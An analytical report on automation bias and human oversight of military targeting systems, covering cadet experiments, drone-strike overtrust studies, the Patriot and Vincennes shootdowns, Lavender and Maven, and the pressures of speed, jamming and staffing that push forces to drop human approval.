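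Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and putting more weight on tested software is sensible. In the experiment, though, the description did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers made it right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The cadets had no way to discover this. Operators who have learned to trust tested software also risk misplacing their trust if the tests did not resemble the conditions in which they use it.

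### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14% answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% in the original nine-country survey. They were also more positive than the civilians about AI's benefits and more sceptical of its accuracy. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points.

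But the study's model gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI made the difference. Once the model controlled for group, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Nor did practice score, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Something else about being a West Point cadet in 2025 seems to have mattered.

Military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but the two groups may have differed before the cadets began training, because West Point selects its students. Cadets may also have taken the survey more seriously because their course director sent it. They all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for country. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters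 little because recognising an aeroplane doesn't depend on technical knowledge, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the spread of AI tools in between.

The experiment also left out most of what makes supervision hard. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes and faced no consequences for a mistake. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed failures when they had other tasks to do and the automation was constantly reliable, but the survey had neither condition. It was also too short for cadets to become careless after weeks of correct output. The researchers could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A cadet's ability to reject a bad recommendation in a short survey is therefore weak evidence of whether the same cadet, in the fifth hour of a watch, would notice an aircraft that the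 software had missed.

### Whether soldiers reject correct advice

The numbers in the third row of the table can't support either conclusion that Kahn and colleagues drew from them, although they appear to show widespread algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to AI advice, and that people in both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

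If a cadet calls an aeroplane hostile, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps that answer, the cadet hasn't rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues don't state whether they excluded such rounds, but their counts imply that they included them. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, it gave cadets correct advice about 258 times. The researchers classed 229 of those rounds as aversion. For all 229 to be real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in 89% of the rounds with correct advice, although they had scored 77% on the same task when practising. The same calculation for civilians gives 90%.

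In many of the cases counted as rejections, therefore, the participant must have been right from the start and the AI must have agreed. By this measure, a group that never changed an answer would score about 50% for aversion, however accurate it was. The scores of 44% and 45% mostly reflect how rarely participants changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues warn that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI. The researchers recorded every first answer, so they could recalculate the result using only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the person's first answer. Until somebody does this, the study supports a claim about how cadets respond to wrong advice, but not to correct advice.

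The nine-country survey has a similar weakness. People with the least background in AI changed their answers less often than people with a moderate background, which Horowitz and Kahn interpret as slight algorithm aversion. The result could equally mean that the people with the least background were less inclined to accept wrong advice.

This gap in the evidence matters because an operator who wrongly overrules software can also kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

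### Advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference in a simulation of drone warfare. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

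The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random. It disagreed with the participant's first answer half the time. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 people from a university, and the second online with 423.

| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
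| Participants reversed the decision to fire or hold fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers overall | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so its advice did harm only in the half of trials in which it disagreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

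These rates are several times those in the aeroplane experiment, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The tasks also differed. In the easier aeroplane rounds, participants had seen enough to work out the right answer, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fleeting memory to rely on and rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100. Those who gave way to the robot had started at about 50, compared with about 66 for those who kept their first answer. This suggests that people defer to software most when the evidence is poor, which is often when a commander most wants a second opinion.

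In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been better at the task, deferring to it would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without evidence, since nobody told them during the simulation which answers were right. An operator who receives new software without learning how often it errs in the field is in a similar position.

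Participants resisted somewhat more when the robot contradicted an answer of "civilian" than when it contradicted "enemy". The researchers interpret this as reluctance to simulate killing, which suggests that people took the exercise seriously. They also note that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets and was not particularly stressful. We cannot tell from these results how a trained drone crew would behave.

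In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months working through command-and-control simulations with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant, which helped them with tasks such as validating targets. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

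The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets (48%) changed their answer. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again. At first, the robot adviser persuaded 49% of its cadets and the human adviser persuaded 48%. But the human adviser's group had only 21 cadets, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

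The dilemma had no correct answer, so these cadets did not necessarily trust their adviser too much. Tossell and colleagues also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answer without advice, and some people would probably have changed their minds anyway. Still, the cadets readily shifted their judgements about civilian lives toward the latest advice. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong identifications may not extend to decisions about how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

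### From cadets to serving operators

Research on soldiers' opinions suggests they are cautious about AI. Kahn and colleagues, summarising two studies by Paul Lushenko (one with Robert Sparrow), report that people in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". However, opinions are a weak guide to behaviour. In the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

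Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population. It gives reason to doubt that findings from students and the general public apply directly to soldiers. But cadets are students too, averaging about 23 years old at West Point and 19 in Tossell's study. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and officers in mid-career or later.

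It is hard to predict how such people would differ from cadets. A specialist who has identified aircraft for ten years should recognise them better than a cadet does, and the rough calculation above suggests that this skill matters a lot. But the specialist may also have seen the software be right thousands of times, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey think people learn to stop checking. Training also does not make up for a badly designed display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

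Unlike experimental subjects, soldiers also work under orders about when to rely on a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than pilots can, and intervening makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to manage over-reliance because they can control users in this way through training, testing and doctrine.

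Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures might themselves tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who then approved a bad target would be following instructions, and the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote them. A survey of individual cadets cannot detect this problem, so Kahn and colleagues suggest testing for it with whole teams in a laboratory.

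## What has happened in war when people supervised automated targeting?

In the experiments, researchers chose when the machine would be wrong, but after a wartime error, investigators have to work out what the machine displayed and why the crew acted on it. They have done so in some detail for three shootdowns by highly automated air defences: those of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 by American Patriot missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.

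A person may approve a wrong attack because she trusted the machine too much, but there are other possible reasons. Her orders may have required her to trust it, the data on her screen may have been wrong in a way she couldn't detect, or the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire) may have allowed an attack on weak evidence.

### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

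In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence described what happened to the second in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). As it began to descend, its flight path matched the pattern that Patriot's software used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

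According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Both figures can be correct if the crew's minute was only part of those three.

Much of the crew's information was wrong or missing. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous"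 operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew's orders encouraged them to fire. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is approaching may lose its radar and some of its people. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within procedures and rules of engagement.

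The British board listed eight contributory factors, including a return route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. A more sceptical operator could have affected only a few of them.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how they tried to get one. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

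Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's consent to each engagement, while its automatic mode gives the operator only a veto. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect required a form of consent, because nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

In April the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference involving the radar. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the end of the flight. With no ballistic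 missile to find, the interceptor locked on to the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The makeshift consent step failed because the order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The director's belief in the false track contributed, but according to Hawley, the director had not yet decided to shoot at it.

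The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version of the official finding, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's version, nobody was considering the aircraft at all. Closer scrutiny of the F/A-18 could have saved it in the first version, but in Hawley's, somebody would have needed to doubt the track itself. In both versions, people at more than one post believed there was a missile when there wasn't, so having more supervisors did not help.

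A Patriot operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

Hawley doesn't say how much time was available in this case. He reports that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence school, asked afterwards how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

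### Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties

Patriot also succeeded at missile defense, the job the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot units engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Including the two friendly aircraft, there were 11 engagements, of which 18% hit the wrong target. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The same performance looks reckless as a share of engagements but safe as a share of sorties. When most of what a system observes is harmless, as at the depot fence, even rare misclassifications can account for a large share of the alerts. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot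 units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Neither figure shows what share of the software's errors crews caught. Calculating that share would require knowing how often the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War but gives no count. Accidents alone make supervisors look worse than they are, because accidents are investigated and the errors that crews catch may go unrecorded.

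### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a computer run that battle was reasonable because the risk of doing nothing was so high. Patriot works lower down, in airspace cluttered with friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft there because it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly and gave operators few chances to influence it.

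When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But from 1988 it upgraded the system to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, although scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. CSET found that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

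Meanwhile the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Its own investigators later criticised the training for "rote drills". Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this reliance on automation would lead to trouble. He has an obvious interest in an account that proves him right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also reported that operators were trained to trust the system.

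This makes the Patriot cases different from most laboratory studies of automation bias, where students who follow a faulty aid have usually decided for themselves how far to rely on it. The Patriot crews' commanders had made much of that decision for them, in the manuals and the drills. CSET notes that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. That seems to fit the Tornado case, since the British account describes a crew who decided to launch. A human was formally in the loop, but in Hawley's view an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

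Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that human approval acts as a fail-safe because the operator can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. Human approval did not prevent Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, but people did eventually stop the friendly-fire shootdowns. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred it from firing without specific Air Force permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again during the invasion. The restriction was risky because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to request permission. Hawley says it took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

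Orders can change how people supervise a weapon a good deal after it is fielded, for better or worse. The Army discouraged Patriot's automatic mode in 1984 but had made it the default by 2002, and in 2003 commanders improvised a new form of consent within days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a force fields a weapon, and that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems. The all-or-nothing design of Patriot's automatic mode supports this argument, but the changes in how the Army used the system do not.

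### The USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking air threats and guiding missiles at them. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the plane with two missiles, killing all of the nearly 300 people on board.

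*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, describes how the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. Aegis also picked up the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

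The captain then asked what track 4474 was doing. By that time the Aegis computer had given the airliner another ship's track number, 4131, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The captain heard that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. The ship's own radar showed that the airliner was climbing. The airliner didn't answer any of the ten radio warnings, none of which went out on the air traffic control frequencies.

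Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the evidence for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He said the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Between the first report that the aircraft was descending and the decision to fire, 20 to 30 seconds passed. Crowe called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake, and noted that three other members of the watch had supported the reading, perhaps not independently. He doubted that the error was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, still silent and still low enough to attack.

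Crowe's review doesn't quite support the claim, made by Kahn and colleagues and by CSET, that the crew rejected a correct identification. He wrote that Aegis collected accurate sensor data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. People applied the label "F-14", and they misread or discounted accurate readings that counted against it. The computer's reuse of a track number contributed to the confusion, and the large displays did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

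Crowe was not neutral. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and blamed Iran. Cox notes that Crowe also told the press the ship had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. But his point about aircraft type agrees with both accounts of how the crew worked. The Vincennes is good evidence that people under stress can misidentify a target even when the sensor data are right, but it is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion.

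Commander David Carlson, on the frigate USS Sides, did defer to Aegis that morning. He had judged the contact to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily, gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions, and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he did not pass on his assessment.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

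CSET uses the two systems as a natural comparison, since they do similar work for services with different habits.

| Function | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Manual identification | A person labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automated identification | Automatic identification mode | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks | Software labels the track |
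| Engagement by consent | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM | Software picks out threats; a person must fire |
| Engagement under veto | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special | Software fires unless a person halts it |

CSET describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The Army's guidance favoured the bottom row, while the Navy's training and staffing favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can still do it by hand when the system is in an autonomous mode.

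The comparison is useful, but the systems and the circumstances differed. A crew can switch on Aegis's identification aids one at a time, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for consent, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle. One shootdown in 1988 and two in 2003 are not enough to show which service's approach is safer.

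A Navy that prefers human judgement isn't necessarily cautious. CSET quotes a training manual from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down. Sailors were taught that IFF equipment might be faulty and that they should send aircraft to look at an unknown contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, the rule was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could still become a target, much as the Tornado did.

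In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired on a second. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second engagement. It also quotes commentary that the ship's watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient, which would limit the benefit of leaving decisions to people.

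### Lavender and Gospel

Air-defence crews judge a few contacts at a time, usually within minutes. The software Israel has used in Gaza analyses large amounts of intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve. One program, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures, and another, Lavender, marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

The most detailed public account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They told him that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that an officer might spend only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

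If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex could remove women but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his old phone, and the officers described errors of that sort. Approving a target on this check alone would be supervision in name only, even if the officer spent ten minutes on it.

The Israeli army denied the account in a statement published by the Guardian. It said it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

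Later reporting has cast doubt on part of Abraham's story. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, conclude that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected its rules of engagement, specifically how much confidence in a target its commanders required. Their judgement is a brief footnote that relies on Dwoskin's reporting and leaves the wider controversy aside, so it should carry less weight than a full investigation.

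The two accounts differ on how officers reviewed targets but partly agree on the rules. Abraham's sources said the army had adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample by hand, and had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Commanders who use a list knowing that about 10% of it is wrong are deliberately accepting those errors, not trusting the software blindly. If that is what happened, the commanders' decision mattered more than the junior officer's 20-second review.

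Records of how long officers spent on each proposal, what evidence they opened and how many proposals they rejected could settle the dispute about review. The public argument is instead based on anonymous interviews and official statements.

### What review time can show

Automated targeting software can produce targets faster than people can examine them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 in one day.

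Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and ten reviewers each have six hours to check them. Their combined 60 hours allow 3.6 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can check 240 targets. The other 760 must wait or go forward without a proper check.

An average of 3.6 minutes available per proposal doesn't show how the reviewers used the time. They might dismiss 900 weak proposals in 20 seconds each, which takes 300 minutes, and have 33 minutes left for each of the other 100. Or they might approve all 1,000 after a glance and spend the rest of the day on something else.

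The same problem affects the figure of 20 seconds. That is enough time for a final signature if three analysts have already spent a day on the file, but far too little if the signature is the only human check. More time doesn't guarantee a real review either, since a reviewer who sees only the software's own summary could study it for an hour without finding an error. The time available can't show whether a real review took place, but it does limit how much checking was possible. An army that claims 15 minutes of scrutiny for each of those 1,000 targets would have to account for the other 190 hours of review.

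### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines image recognition, machine learning and data from many sources to help people find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also say it made accurate targeting 100 times faster, but that is about the ratio between the two staffs, so the staffing figure may be more reliable.

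Cutting staff saves money and time, but it also removes people who might have noticed an error. The loss of protection depends on what the 2,000 people were doing, and it may be small if most of them were copying information from one system to another.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that Maven got information to senior commanders for their decisions in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. They consider such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

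This account documents faster delivery of information and describes a person making the final decision. It doesn't include how long a commander or analyst spent on each target, how many proposals people rejected, or what they could see besides the software's output. The hours saved could have gone into checking targets more carefully or into striking more of them, and the number of targets suggests that at least some of the time went into striking more.

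The account also does not trace any wrongful strike to Maven, but this offers little reassurance because Kahn and colleagues were studying cadets, not investigating strikes. To attribute a wrongful strike to the software, an investigator would have to show that it proposed or misidentified the target, and find out what the person who approved the target had seen. If a building that was a barracks ten years ago is now a clinic and nobody has updated the database, Maven might pass on the old entry, but a staff officer working by hand from the same database would make the same mistake more slowly.

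### Separating the causes

In the table, the Lavender row depends mainly on Abraham's interviews, which the Israeli army disputes.

| Case | Individual over-trust | Orders that required trust | Bad data | Permissive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Possible, but hard to separate from training | Yes | Broad missile criteria, failed transponder, missing code | Yes, for self-defence |
| F/A-18 | Possible belief in the false track | Yes, in training and doctrine | A missile that did not exist | Unclear |
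| Vincennes | Little aboard; some on USS Sides | No | Accurate sensor data, but a wrong code and a reused track number | Yes, the crew need not wait for an attack |
| Lavender | Disputed | Reported | Reported, about 10% of cases | Reported |

One way to isolate over-trust is to imagine a sceptical operator with the same screen, orders and time. A sceptical Patriot operator might have held fire for another half-minute and saved the Tornado. But she would have been going against her training, with no data link to headquarters and what looked like a missile coming at her. In the F/A-18 case, on Hawley's account, doubting the track might not have been enough, because the director needed to know what mode the batteries were in. A director who doubted the track could still have ordered the launchers to ready while checking it, with the same result.

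Aboard the Vincennes, being sceptical would have meant doubting a colleague's report. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room pursued the possibility.

A sceptic reviewing the targets Lavender proposed would have made a difference only if she had other evidence to consult and the authority to reject them. If her commanders had already decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable, she could have removed the mistakes she recognised, but she would still have approved many others.

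## Why do better sensors and software create pressure to drop human approval?

As sensors and software speed up the other steps in an attack, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a targeting cell needs ten minutes to find and identify a target, and a commander then needs one minute to approve the attack. Approval takes 9% of the total time. If new software cuts finding and identifying to ten seconds, approval takes 86%, even though the commander is no slower than before. Anyone trying to save more time will then look first at the approval step.

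Approval also needs people and, if they are far from the weapon, a working radio link. New technology can make time, people and links scarcer, though it can sometimes do the opposite.

### More targets than people can check

A camera that sees twice as far covers four times the area. If potential targets are spread evenly across the ground, it will detect four times as many, but the number of people who check them won't automatically increase.

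Suppose a cell receives 40 proposed targets an hour and can properly check only 30. After six hours, 60 proposals are waiting, and a new one joining the queue will wait two hours. That delay hardly matters for a bridge, but a missile launcher that moves every half hour will be gone by the time its proposal is checked.

The commander can add reviewers, discard the weakest proposals, shorten the check or drop it. Shortening the check is tempting because it requires no extra resources and keeps a person formally in the loop. But if the check becomes too short to reveal an error, the approval is nominal.

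Although longer range gives the operator more to check, better sensors can also reduce her workload by distinguishing threats from harmless people more accurately. The depot software described earlier mislabelled 5% of the harmless people it saw, and so flagged about 50 of them a year. A sharper camera that cut the error rate to 1% would reduce that to about 10.

### Seconds to decide

The need for speed created early pressure to automate air defence. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the American military's interest in automating it to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic air attack.

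A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view at 20 kilometres arrives in about 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, one person judging them in turn has under 7 seconds for each.

The operator has even less time than that, because she must decide early enough for an interceptor to reach the missile before impact. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres a second, and the captain wants it to meet the missile 8 kilometres away to leave time for a second shot. The missile reaches that point after 40 seconds and the interceptor needs 13 to get there, so it must launch within 27 seconds. If the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track, the operator has about 22 seconds to decide on one missile, or about 2 seconds each for ten.

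The calculation also leaves out things that would help the captain. Ten missiles flying in formation may need only one decision. Several people can share the work. An aircraft or another ship may detect the missiles sooner, and detection at 40 kilometres would double the time from 67 seconds to 133. The captain can also authorise the defences an hour beforehand to fire by themselves if a raid comes, and switch them back afterwards.

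The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the time is enough for a good decision. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to assess a single contact and still made the wrong decision.

Few people object to automating defence against incoming fire. Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, calls the rapid response to an incoming missile a generally accepted necessity, and treats it separately from hunting targets or denying ground to an enemy. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which shoot at incoming projectiles, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. One reason it gives is that their static position limits the environment they operate in.

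People can easily stretch the argument to less urgent cases. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes robots that automatically find whoever has just fired at them and point a laser at the shooter. An officer told Singer that nothing technical prevents the robot from firing a bullet instead. The argument for allowing this is that the shooter may escape while a person decides. But losing the chance to kill a sniper is less serious than losing a ship, and a robot can take cover while its operator decides.

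Singer also cites US Army research from 2004 that found armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. The unarmed robots had neither a gun nor permission to shoot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing approval.

### When the link fails

An operator who approves attacks remotely must receive images from the weapon and send back her decision. If an enemy jams either signal, a weapon that requires her approval cannot attack. Singer found that officers who disliked taking people out of the loop still wanted an exception for robots that had lost contact with their operators.

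If jamming cuts off 60 of every 100 drones before their operators can approve a target, only the other 40 can attack. An army that wants 100 drones to attack must therefore send 250. If it lets drones choose targets when they lose contact, it needs to send only 100. This alternative becomes more attractive as on-board software improves, because it only works if the drone can recognise a target, such as a tank, on its own.

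The operator can also approve a target before the drone enters the jammed area. If she marks a truck, the drone can then steer itself to it with last-mile autonomy. Her approval gives less protection the older it is when the drone strikes. At 50 kilometres an hour, a bus covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds and nearly 17 kilometres in 20 minutes. The operator can judge which vehicles might get in the way over the next 20 seconds, but not over the next 20 minutes.

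Drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

### One operator and many machines

Uncrewed weapons save little on staff if each one needs its own operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can run, which they call fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long she needs to deal with it when she turns back, including the time to understand its situation and plan what it should do next. The estimate is

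fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10. The operator spends 30 seconds with each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

In practice, two robots may need help at once while a third needs none. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the operator must choose which one to help and recall what it was doing. If each additional robot adds 2 seconds to every interaction, the same formula gives about seven robots instead of ten. Operators who don't trust a robot check it sooner, which shortens its neglect time. More robots may also be useless if there are only two targets or if the robots get in one another's way.

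Software can choose which robot the operator sees next, but the operator then depends on its choice. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security guard whose system shows him whichever camera detects the most movement, so he will watch trees blowing during a windstorm.

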